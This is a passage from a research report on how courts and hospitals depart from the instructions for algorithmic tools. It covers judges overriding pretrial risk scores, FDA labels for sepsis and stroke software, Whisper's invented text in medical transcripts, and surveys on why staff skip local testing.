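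Judges probably count the same fact twice in some overrides. The score already accounts for missed court dates, recent convictions and unstable housing. Judges were still less likely to follow a recommendation for release if the person had old warrants or no current address, even though the person had scored well enough to get that recommendation despite them.

The tool recommended release for nearly the same share of Black, Hispanic and white people charged with violent felonies, but judges followed that advice for 43 per cent of white people, 32 per cent of Hispanic people and 26 per cent of Black people. After adjusting for charge, record, housing and other factors, Goh and colleagues still found a gap of 9 percentage points between white and Black people. In non-violent felony cases, judges in the Bronx followed 72 per cent of recommendations for release, while those in Manhattan, Queens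 and Staten Island followed about 40 per cent.

### Judges in other courts

For *Detention or Dissent*, Torres, Vaughn and Williams (2025) observed 330 virtual detention hearings in one New Jersey courtroom that used the PSA. Judges often departed from its recommendations, and they were more likely to do so when a defendant was already under monitoring or faced several charges. They detained most defendants or released them under the strictest monitoring, including some whom the tool rated lower risk. One courtroom can't represent a state, and people who reach a detention hearing are presumably harder cases than most. But the researchers could record the reasons judges gave, which New York's data do not contain.

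In *Federal Probation*, Bechtel and colleagues studied 8,486 people in a local court in a large county in the south-eastern United States in 2017 and 2018. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 53 per cent of cases, but this does not necessarily mean they ignored the PSA in the rest.

But the recommendations came from pretrial services officers, and the county's matrix contained no recommendation to detain anyone. Officers could still enter one in the data system, and did so for 78 per cent of people. They recommended detention for 45 per cent of those with the lowest possible violence score. Judges detained only 39 per cent of people overall.

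| Officer's recommendation | Judge released | Judge detained |
|---|---|---|
| Release (1,867 people) | 81% | 19% |
| Detain (6,619 people) | 55% | 45% |

Most of the disagreement came from judges releasing people whom officers wanted to hold. Unless local rules excluded many charges from the matrix, these judges' decisions were closer to it than the officers' recommendations were. Under the study's measure of adherence, a judge could therefore count as departing from the PSA for rejecting advice that the matrix could not have produced. Officers who recommended detention were not clearly breaking an instruction either, because the county's own system allowed it.

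Judges also differ widely in how often they follow recommendations. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that 15 per cent of judges followed recommendations for release less than 40 per cent of the time, while 22 per cent followed them more than 70 per cent of the time. A judge's age, previous job and area helped to predict the rate, but the researchers' data could not explain half of the variation. A defendant's chance of release may depend heavily on which judge is sitting.

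Counties that say their judges agree with the tool rarely have figures to support the claim. Only three of the places where Movement Alliance Project held interviews could supply any. Douglas County, Kansas, reported that judges followed recommendations 93 per cent of the time, while Polk County, Iowa, reported 76 per cent for a single month and DeKalb County, Illinois, reported 80 per cent. These rates are probably higher than elsewhere, because the places that track them may also be the ones that take the tool most seriously.

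### Whether overrides improve decisions

In the RAND study, judges who usually followed recommendations released more than three times as many people as judges who seldom did, yet the rate of reoffending was no different between the two groups of defendants. This suggests that frequent overrides do not, on average, reflect useful information that judges have and the tool lacks.

Testing individual overrides is harder, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) works around this problem using records from a large mid-Atlantic city. It compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a lenient judge does not look worse just for releasing more people.

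Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of those released miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm would release the 70 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If only 12 of them would miss court or be arrested again, the judge's discretion has made the decisions less accurate. The judge detained some of the algorithm's 70, so their behaviour if released has to be estimated. Angelova and colleagues estimated it from the records of other judges who had released similar people, which is reasonable because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

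The judges did worse than the algorithm on average. Their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of judges did worse than it and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than chance.

These judges overrode the algorithm in both directions, rejecting 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). In New York, by contrast, judges almost always followed advice against release in felony cases. Overriding in either direction can be a mistake if the judge picks the wrong people.

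The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for similar-looking defendants, but they made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the person could afford bail. Weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race and were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also reacted to irrelevant events, becoming less willing to release unrelated, low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

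Judges may care about things other than missed court dates and new arrests, such as the seriousness of a possible crime. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they tried several measures, including one for the social cost of different kinds of misconduct. But their finding comes from one city with one algorithm, and a judge who predicts misconduct poorly there might do better with a worse tool.

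Studies of corrections staff also suggest that overrides seldom improve predictions. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) found no improvement when supervision officers replaced the tool's risk level with their own. *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument* found that the original risk levels of young offenders in Ohio predicted reoffending better than the adjusted ones.

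Staff adjustments also tend to raise the risk level. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* covers 40,539 people in Ontario. Staff overrode the score in 15.4 per cent of cases, and 94.1 per cent of those overrides raised the risk level. An officer who rates someone too low may have to answer for a later crime, but hardly anyone will notice if staff supervise someone more closely than necessary.

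In child welfare, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow a risk score when the software had computed it wrongly. The workers evidently had other information about the family and at least sometimes noticed that the score did not fit.

The two findings are compatible. Angelova and colleagues studied a working algorithm, where most overrides replace a fairly good prediction with a worse one. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied faulty scores, where an override can prevent a serious mistake. A court that banned overrides would usually make more accurate decisions, but its judges could no longer step in when the tool produced faulty scores.

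Whether overrides help or harm overall depends on how often the tool's scores are wrong. Suppose overrides cause 2.4 extra failures per 100 people when the scores are right, as in the mid-Atlantic city, and prevent 20 per 100 (an invented figure) when the scores are wrong. Overrides would then do more good than harm only if more than about 11 per cent of scores were wrong. A court could do better than either extreme by checking its software for errors and by asking judges, before they override the tool, to write down what they know that it doesn't take into account.

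### What the judge was told

The use of COMPAS to lengthen Zilly's sentence is the clearest departure in the court evidence, because the tool's creator testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. Horne's use of the score to rule out probation went against a written caution, though the caution came from the state, not the vendor. The override rates from New York, New Jersey and the RAND study are different because the tools were designed to leave judges discretion, even though judges often used it badly.

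Those rates may obscure real departures, because the court's database has the same entry for a judge who never reads the recommendation as for one who reads it and disagrees. A judge who never reads it may even look compliant, as the misdemeanour figures from New York show.

Courts built their databases to track cases, so the records seldom show what a judge was told about a tool. They hold the charge, the score and the decision, but not the training a judge attended or the wording of the sheet in the case file. A researcher who has only the database can't tell whether a judge distrusted the tool or had never heard how it worked. The form of the advice has also changed over time in New York. ideas42's *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* explains that the city's earlier tool reached judges as a sheet of paper in a packet of case materials, which would have been easy to miss in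 a busy courtroom.

A 2019 survey by the Pretrial Justice Institute, cited by Movement Alliance Project, found that only 52 per cent of jurisdictions with a decision framework tracked how often judges' decisions matched it. It would help if courts recorded a short reason for each override and whether the judge had opened the assessment. Without such records, researchers have to sit in courtrooms, as Torres and colleagues did, or ask the judges themselves.

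## Hospital evidence on clinical software used outside its label or settings

A hospital can receive more exact instructions than a court or a police force, because software that counts as a medical device comes with a label that a regulator has reviewed. But much clinical software has no such label, and its instructions may consist only of a suggested setting and advice to test the software locally. Software that looks for blocked brain arteries has a clear rule for its use, but there is little evidence on whether doctors follow it. There are plenty of data on sepsis warnings, but the vendor leaves the most important setting to the hospital.

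### What a label covers

Clinical decision support is software that helps doctors and nurses decide how to care for a patient, such as reminders, warnings about drug interactions, and alarms for patients who may be getting worse. In the United States, only some of it counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains the boundary in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

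Software is regulated as a device unless it meets all four of these conditions. It may not analyse medical images or continuous signals such as a heart trace. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses and single test results. It must support a health professional's decision without directing it. It must let that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they rely on their own judgment.

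A device's label specifies its purpose, patients, users and place in the workflow. These can differ considerably even between two tools for the same illness. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which an infection leads to organ damage. The FDA authorised the first AI tool for sepsis, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Authorizes First AI-Enabled Test to Predict Sepsis* (2024). Two years later, the FDA (2026) cleared a device from Bayesian Health that displays the words "Sepsis Risk High" in a patient's electronic record.

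| | Sepsis ImmunoScore | Bayesian Health device |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help assess the risk of sepsis within 24 hours | Help detect or predict sepsis within 24 hours |
| Patients | Adults whose doctors suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture | Adults in emergency or acute hospital care, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis |
| Users | Licensed health professionals | Licensed health professionals |
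| Timing | A single prediction | Continuous monitoring |
| Not validated for | Some inpatient settings, such as intensive care and labour wards | Children, maternity patients, people who had surgery in the past 90 minutes, unstabilised trauma patients |
| Limit on the output | Not the sole basis for judging sepsis | Not the sole basis for judging sepsis |

Using the ImmunoScore on every adult in an emergency department would be outside its label, but that is the normal use of the Bayesian device. Even a detailed label can cover patients on whom the device has not been validated. The company behind the Bayesian device has not validated it on maternity patients, but a woman in labour is an adult in acute care, so she seems to belong to its stated population. A hospital that used the device on her would arguably be within the label.

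BioWorld's *FDA advises on intended use of software* notes that American clinicians are free to use medical products outside their labels, so this departure from instructions is not in itself an offence.

Many tools have no label for hospitals to follow. MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026) reports that many AI tools for sepsis have operated without FDA review. European law is broader. *Developing Clinical Decision (Support) Systems Combining the Scientific and Regulatory Perspective* reports that the EU's Medical Device Regulation widened the definition of a device to include clinical decision support.

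### Stroke software and the scans it doesn't flag

When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors may be able to remove it, but they have to find it quickly. Several companies sell software that analyses brain scans for these blockages, and the FDA authorised the first such product in 2018. *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* explains that a flagged scan moves up the radiologist's reading queue. These products are triage tools, so the radiologist still has to read every scan, including those without a flag.

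In an April 2022 letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, the FDA reminded health care providers that the software cannot rule out a blockage in a brain artery. The agency feared that clinicians were using it for diagnosis and that a patient whose scan wasn't flagged might go untreated. It also advised providers to find out which arteries each product covers, because some products don't check them all.

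The FDA gave its evidence in one sentence of the letter: "information from real-world use" suggested that providers "may not be aware" of the intended use. It did not say how many hospitals were involved, cite any incidents or describe what anyone had done. The agency may have had good grounds, since manufacturers have to report certain problems with their devices, but a reader can't tell from the letter whether the misuse was common or had hurt anyone. The FDA's sentence is also only about what clinicians know, and a radiologist who has never heard of the intended use may still read every scan out of habit.

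The evidence that the misuse would be dangerous is much better. *AI-support for the detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions* (Van Leeuwen, Becks and colleagues, 2023) followed one product for a year in the Netherlands. The software found 56 of the 81 blockages in 491 scans. It caught 31 of 34 in the first stretch of the middle cerebral artery but only 19 of 38 in the next stretch, M2.

Based on the study's accuracy figures, the software left about 399 scans unflagged, and 25 of those (about 1 in 16) showed a blockage, compared with about 1 in 6 of all scans. An unflagged scan is therefore somewhat reassuring, and a busy doctor might rely on that result alone, but a hospital that did so would have missed nearly a third of the blockages. The review *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* cites a similar weakness in another evaluation, where software detected 69.2 per cent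 of M2 blockages and more than 87.3 per cent of those in the first stretch.

Doctors in one stroke network evidently did not treat a low software score as final. In *CATalyze-AI*, the software gave 54 patients a low probability of a blockage after a scan of their blood vessels, and 14 of them (26 per cent) still had a procedure to remove a clot. After plain scans, 20 of 69 patients with low scores (29 per cent) had the procedure. But the figures include only patients whose clots somebody found, so they can't show whether other patients with low scores had a blockage that everyone missed.

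Vivek Bansal, a physician quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, suggested that any overreliance on the software may come from teams trying to do the right thing for a patient under time pressure.

A product's place in the workflow can also vary between hospitals. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* describes an FDA-cleared tool for finding bleeding in the brain. Radiologists could see its markings while reading the scan, and some configurations could also reorder the queue. These uses carry different risks, because a radiologist who sees the markings first may look less carefully at the rest of the scan. Either use is off-label if the FDA cleared the product only for the other.

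### Sepsis tools that the FDA had not reviewed

Hospitals were already using sepsis alerts widely when the FDA issued guidance on decision support in 2022. The USC Schaeffer Center summarised research suggesting that the agency would regulate most decision support for critical illness because the decisions are so urgent. *Strengthening the use of artificial intelligence within healthcare delivery organizations* (2024) describes this as an "urgent dilemma" for 6,129 hospitals. A hospital could switch off its sepsis tool and lose the warnings, or keep using software that the FDA considered an unreviewed device. Switching it off is risky because each hour of delay in treatment can reduce survival by 8 per cent, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*.

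The 2024 paper found that sepsis tools remained in broad, routine use. No hospital had publicly reported turning one off over compliance concerns, and the FDA had not publicly taken action against any hospital for using one. This is weak evidence about what happened in private, because hospitals have little reason to announce that they have switched off an alert. The paper also stated that no commercial sepsis tool had FDA clearance, but this was probably already out of date when the paper appeared in June 2024, two months after the agency authorised the ImmunoScore.

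A hospital in this position could follow its vendor's instructions exactly and still be using a product that the FDA had never examined. Without FDA review, an inspector had no approved label to compare with the hospital's practice. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* noted that 170 hospitals and other providers had adopted the sepsis tool from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, and that no formal system existed to monitor its safety across them.

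The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* notes that the agency removed automation bias and time pressure from its discussion of one of the four conditions, which lets more software escape regulation. Sepsis alerts mostly do not benefit, because the January guidance still lists software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as an example of a device. The guidance also keeps time pressure in the condition about independent review, because a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

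The guidance is not binding, so hospitals with older tools still face much the same choice as in 2024, though they can now buy a sepsis product that the FDA has reviewed.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. When the score passes a threshold, staff receive an alert.

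In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a critical evaluation of this version. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier research on admitted patients, which found that the model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases at standard alerting thresholds. Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so for every 100 patients with sepsis, it would flag 33, along with about 240 patients who did not have it. Because the thresholds were standard, an unusual local setting can't explain these results, although local testing before launch might have revealed them sooner.

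Part of the problem was that the model was designed to use antibiotic orders as one of its predictors. A score could therefore rise because a doctor had already begun to treat an infection, and the doctor would learn very little from an alert at that point.

Epic's second version, released in 2022, addressed this and let each hospital retrain the model on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had retrained it. The second version outperformed the first at every site. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers calculated the score at which the model would catch 60 per cent of cases at each site.

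| Health system | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out under the first-hour rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

Hospitals may set their alerts above or below these comparison scores, but the scores show why Epic can't set one threshold for all its customers. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of the new version and left each health system to choose its own after local validation. If all four systems had kept 25, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. The other three would have caught more, but with extra false alerts.

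The last column of the table reflects a more definite instruction. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if the blood count result is not yet available, because these scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that period, who made up 30 per cent of all cases at Michigan. A nurse who takes a low score as reassuring during that hour makes the same mistake as a doctor who trusts an unflagged brain scan. A hospital could prevent this by setting the software to hide the score until the blood count arrives.

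By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. Many hospitals were therefore relying on a model whose weaknesses researchers had published four years earlier. Keeping an old version departs from the vendor's instructions only if the vendor has told customers to replace it.

### When a local threshold is a departure

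A hospital that sets Epic's threshold at 14 or 37 has not departed from Epic's instructions if it first tested the model on its own patients. Epic offers 25 as a starting point and instructs hospitals to choose a threshold through such testing. The Washington County sheriff's office did depart from Amazon's advice, because it ignored a specific number that Amazon had recommended.

An auditor therefore can't judge compliance from the threshold alone. Suppose two hospitals both use a threshold of 25. One compared several settings on its own patients and found that 25 worked best, while the other kept the number it started with. Their configuration files would show the same threshold, but only the second hospital has departed from the instructions. To tell them apart, the auditor would have to ask for the validation report. Many hospitals may not have one, since Wong and colleagues note that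 health systems commonly introduce such tools without internal validation. Surveys of hospitals have examined this practice in more detail.

A hospital may raise its alert threshold because nurses complain about constant alerts. This can be sensible, because staff who receive fewer false alerts may take the remaining ones more seriously. But a hospital that changes the threshold, as Epic allows, is also responsible for checking how many cases of sepsis the new setting misses. The same applies to silencing, in which the software suppresses repeat alerts for the same patient for several hours. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour silence would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false.

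The model may perform worse in hospitals that use it as delivered, without retraining it locally. This study doesn't measure whether it does, or by how much, because all four health systems had retrained the model.

A local change is harder to justify for a device with a fixed cutoff on its label. The FDA reviews evidence of the product's accuracy at the vendor's settings, and a hospital that moved the cutoff could no longer rely on that evidence. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* advises hospitals not to assume a vendor's setting is best everywhere, and to consider adjusting thresholds after local validation. This is good statistical advice because, as with Turnitin's detector, a larger share of alerts are false when the condition is rarer. For a labelled device, however, a hospital that finds the setting unsuitable should take its results to the vendor before changing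 anything. The label may allow an adjustment, and if it doesn't, the vendor can seek permission for one.

### Whisper in medical records

OpenAI warned against using Whisper, its speech-to-text model, in "high-risk domains" and advised against using it in "decision-making contexts" where errors could seriously affect the outcome. The Associated Press investigation *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) reported that by October 2024 more than 30,000 clinicians in 40 health systems had nevertheless started using a product built on Whisper. The product, made by the company Nabla, transcribes and summarises conversations between doctors and patients. Nabla estimated that the product had been used in 7 million visits.

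Whisper sometimes writes sentences that nobody spoke. In one recording the speaker mentioned "two other girls and one lady", and Whisper added that they were Black. In another it inserted a nonexistent medicine called "hyperactivated antibiotics". Developers told the journalists that these errors tend to occur during pauses, background noise or music, all of which are common in a consulting room.

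Computer scientists found 187 instances of invented text in transcripts of more than 13,000 short, clear recordings, a rate of about 1.4 per cent. A University of Michigan researcher, however, found invented text in eight of every ten public-meeting transcripts he inspected, and one developer found it in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts.

Much of the difference may come from the length of the recordings, since a low error rate per clip can mean a high one per visit. If each short clip has a 1.4 per cent chance of containing an invention, then by the formula used earlier for face searches, a conversation as long as 50 clips has about an even chance of containing at least one. This assumes the errors are independent, which they probably aren't, because a noisy room affects a whole recording.

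None of these figures measures how often invented text appears in medical records. Nabla had trained its version further on medical language, which may have made inventions rarer, and its tool produces summaries as well as transcripts. Allison Koenecke of Cornell University and Mona Sloane of the University of Virginia judged nearly 40 per cent of the inventions they examined to be harmful or concerning.

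It is less clear who departed from OpenAI's instructions. A hospital that bought Nabla's product had Nabla as its vendor, and its doctors may never have seen OpenAI's warning. Nabla knew that Whisper could invent text, and its use of Whisper went against the plain sense of OpenAI's advice. Medicine is high-risk by any ordinary meaning of the term, and doctors use the notes of earlier visits to decide on treatment. Nabla could argue that writing a note is not making a decision, and that a doctor has to edit and approve each note. That approval and Nabla's additional training may have reduced the risk.

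OpenAI also had little means of enforcing its warning. Anyone can download Whisper and run it on their own computer, and people downloaded one recent version more than 4.2 million times in a month. Amazon can at least close the account of a police force that breaks its terms, but OpenAI can't withdraw a copy already on someone else's machine.

Nabla replied that it was aware of the problem and working on it. In Healthcare IT News' *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, the company said it detects invented content from doctors' manual edits and feedback, which it called "a precise measure of real-world performance".

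Nabla's method can overstate accuracy because it relies on doctors' edits, which reveal only the errors that doctors notice. If a doctor approves a note with an invented symptom in it, the method counts the sentence as correct, so measured accuracy would be highest where doctors checked least. Nobody can check the notes against the conversations afterwards, because Nabla erased the recordings for what it called "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told journalists that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

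Erasing the audio leaves the doctor's memory as the only check on the note. It does protect patients' privacy, and one California legislator refused to let her child's doctor share a recording with technology companies. Nabla could have kept a small sample of recordings, with patients' consent, and compared them with the approved notes. The company also told the journalists that its requirement for doctors to review each note "could change", which would remove the main safeguard it had offered in its defence.

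### Alert overrides and off-label use

Clinicians often dismiss alerts, but these dismissals, like judges' overrides, are usually permitted. The labels of both FDA-reviewed sepsis tools forbid staff to rely on the output alone, so a doctor who dismisses an alert after examining the patient and finding no sign of sepsis has used the tool correctly.

At the thresholds where the second version of Epic's sepsis model catches 60 per cent of cases, between 74 and 87 per cent of flagged patients did not have sepsis. Wong and colleagues also calculated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop within 12 hours. Staff could therefore dismiss 95 per cent of alerts and be right every time, but the dismissal rate alone, like the judges' override rates, can't show whether they read the alerts.

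False alerts do cause problems. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* reports that many trainee doctors find existing sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful. Doctors who feel that way may dismiss a correct alert out of habit. That would be poor care and might breach a hospital policy on responding to alerts, but it is different from using the tool on the wrong patients or for the wrong purpose.

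The misuse that worried the FDA in 2022 was doctors treating unflagged scans as clear, which means agreeing with the software too readily rather than overriding it. Hospital systems can record each dismissed alert, but they have nothing to record when the software issues no alert. Hard stops on alerts, which researchers have tested in trials, would not prevent this misuse.

Published counts of off-label use of medical AI are hard to find, but there is some evidence on attitudes. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, respondents disagreed about whether professionals should use an AI tool only for the purpose its makers intended. Some feared that a strict rule would stifle innovation, and one pointed out that doctors already prescribe diabetes medicines for weight loss. Others thought off-label use was too risky because nobody would have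 tested the tool for the new purpose.

Hospitals could measure some off-label use with records they already keep. For stroke software, they would need the times when the software processed each scan, the radiologist reported on it, and the stroke team decided whether to treat or transfer the patient. If teams regularly ruled out treatment after the software had not flagged a scan and before any imaging specialist had read it, they were probably using a triage tool to make a diagnosis. For a sepsis device, a hospital could compare the wards where the software runs with the label.

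## Surveys and interviews on why users depart from instructions

A hospital's records may show that a stroke team ruled out treatment before anyone had read the scan, but not whether the team misunderstood the software, was short of time or had good reason to trust it. To learn that, researchers have to ask users or watch them work. The fullest accounts come from American courts, where staff who departed from the rules usually had a reason, though often a self-protective one. Hospital surveys provide better evidence of how often users skip steps than of why they do.

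Much of this evidence, like the police records, is about rules that vendors did not write, but users' reasons for breaking them probably apply to vendors' instructions too.

### Three studies of pretrial courts

Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, studied the officers who prepare risk assessments before a defendant's first hearing. Riley interviewed 26 supervisors and data analysts from 11 states, then 48 people in Virginia, mostly pretrial officers and supervisors but also 16 public defenders, and visited eight jurisdictions to shadow officers and watch bail hearings. Virginia's 35 pretrial agencies all use a questionnaire called the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument. A state department sets the rules and maintains the case management software, so its role for local agencies is roughly that of a vendor.

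The other two studies focus on judges. For *The Intuitive-Override Model*, DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges in three cities that adopted the PSA, the pretrial tool described earlier, early on. Each interview lasted 45 to 90 minutes, but the article does not give the number of judges. Its title refers to a theory that judges decide mostly by intuition and should check their intuition with deliberate reasoning. The researchers used this theory to interpret the interviews but did not test it.

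For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges, or 44 per cent of those who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts. Esthappan, a sociologist at Northwestern University and the American Bar Foundation, also watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts and interviewed 46 lawyers and pretrial officers for context.

### Instructions that never reached the user

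Courts that adopted the PSA received training and technical help. Judges still told DeMichele and colleagues that they wanted to know how its developers built it, how often it was wrong and where its recommendations came from. One judge said things were harder when people did not come to the meetings about the tool.

Hospital administrators may overestimate how clearly they communicate their rules to staff. In December 2025 the health information company Wolters Kluwer sponsored an online survey of 256 health care providers and 262 administrators. According to the company's report, *Shadow AI*, 42 per cent of administrators strongly agreed that their organisation communicated its AI policies clearly, compared with 30 per cent of providers. Administrators were also more than three times as likely to have helped develop or review those policies, and people who help write a policy are poor judges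 of whether it is clear to others.

There is even less evidence on whether users open a vendor's documentation. A US rule finalised in late 2023 requires makers of certified health record software to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its intended use, target patients and known risks (The Regulatory Review, *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, 2026). The California Attorney General (2026) likened this disclosure, known as a model card, to a nutrition label. Nobody appears to have published figures on how often doctors or hospital managers look at model cards.

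In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC, the federal office that certifies the software, has nevertheless proposed to abolish the requirement. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. That is a weak argument because the requirement was only about a year old. Model cards could also be useful even if few doctors read them, because a hospital committee can read them before it buys or switches on a tool. Health record software could help settle whether the cards are useful by counting how often anyone opens them.

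A judge whom Esthappan calls Brown said in an interview that if he arrives in court unprepared, he opens the defendant's file and jumps to the risk score. If he has no time for the rest of the file, he is unlikely to consult a manual on what the score means.

### Unclear instructions

Virginia's questionnaire asks whether the defendant has a job. One officer told Riley that the threshold was 20 hours a week and that he counted work off the books, because he thought the question was really about how people spend their time. A colleague in the same agency put the threshold at 30 hours and did not count odd jobs, so at least one of them was wrong.

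The questionnaire also asks about any history of drug abuse. The manual gives examples, including drug treatment "in the past", but doesn't specify how far back to look. One officer relied on convictions, counselling and failed drug tests. Another, in a different jurisdiction, relied on talking to defendants, and pointed out that "a while" can mean two or three years to an officer and three days to an addict. The two officers might score the same person differently while both could claim to be following the manual.

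The PSA doesn't require an interview, but it has a similar problem. One of its questions is about past violent convictions, and someone has to decide which local crimes count as violent. The manager of a rural pretrial agency told Riley that her state had instructed local agencies to fill in the software's fields however made most sense to them. "That's nuts," she said. Agencies that did so were following their instructions, but their scores were no longer comparable.

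### Time pressure and missing tools

Court staff told Esthappan that pretrial hearings last from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, most often about five. One judge receives the reports as the clerk calls the case. Brown's account suggests that time pressure can lead judges to rely too much on a score. Several judges who used scores this way also doubted that the scores were accurate.

In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 17 per cent of respondents admitted using an AI tool that their organisation had not approved. About half of these users did so to work faster, and a third did so because they had no approved tool or the approved one lacked a function they needed. EMARKETER's *Unapproved AI use in hospitals grows as doctors seek faster workflows* reports that about one in ten said they had used an unapproved tool for direct patient care.

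These people broke their employer's policy, but the published results don't cover each tool's terms, so we can't tell whether they also departed from a vendor's instructions. Only about 90 people gave reasons. Wolters Kluwer also sells a competing product, UpToDate Expert AI, which it promotes at the end of the same document, so it benefits from the finding that staff lack suitable approved tools. The finding is still plausible and fits what people say about speed.

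### Hospitals that do not test their models

Vendors often tell hospitals to test a model on their own patients, as Epic does with its sepsis score. The best figures on whether hospitals do so come from an American Hospital Association survey. The association asks the person who knows most about a hospital's information technology to fill it in.

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed the 2023 responses, from 2,425 hospitals. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that 65 per cent of the hospitals used predictive models. Of the hospitals that did, 61 per cent had tested their models locally for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias.

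The other 39 per cent may include hospitals that tested some of their models for accuracy, because *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) separates hospitals that checked most or all of their models from those that checked only some.

| Type of check | Most or all models, 2023 | Most or all models, 2024 | Some or a few models, 2024 | Don't know, 2024 |
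|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | Not asked | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Nong's figures are close to those in the first column, so they probably cover hospitals that tested most or all of their models. In 2023 another 17 per cent of hospitals had tested some of their models for accuracy.

In 2024, about 3 per cent of hospitals reported testing none of their models for accuracy, while five times as many didn't know. A hospital can't show that it followed the vendor's advice if the person who knows most about its software can't tell whether anyone has tested it. Hospitals may lack this knowledge partly because responsibility is spread out. Chang and colleagues found that 74 per cent of hospitals held more than one group or manager accountable for evaluating models.

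*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey but a slightly broader definition of hospitals with predictive models. It found that 47 per cent of these hospitals carried out all three checks on most or all of their models, and 33 per cent carried out none of the checks that widely.

Nong's team suggests reasons why hospitals skip testing, including cost, a lack of technical skills, underestimating the harm a model can do, and a belief that nobody requires it. The hospitals did not give these reasons themselves. There is some support for the first two, since hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or had built models themselves. A small independent hospital that buys a model from its records vendor may have nobody who could run the test.

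Adoption has since outpaced the evidence on testing. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32 per cent a year earlier, mostly to write up notes from consultations. It has no figures on local testing.

### Local knowledge, targets and blame

Some users depart from a tool's advice because they think they know something it leaves out. A Virginia officer told Riley that she would not recommend releasing a homeless daily heroin user with no family or friends, because that person might die of an overdose. The tool estimates the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest, so it does not account for the risk of overdose.

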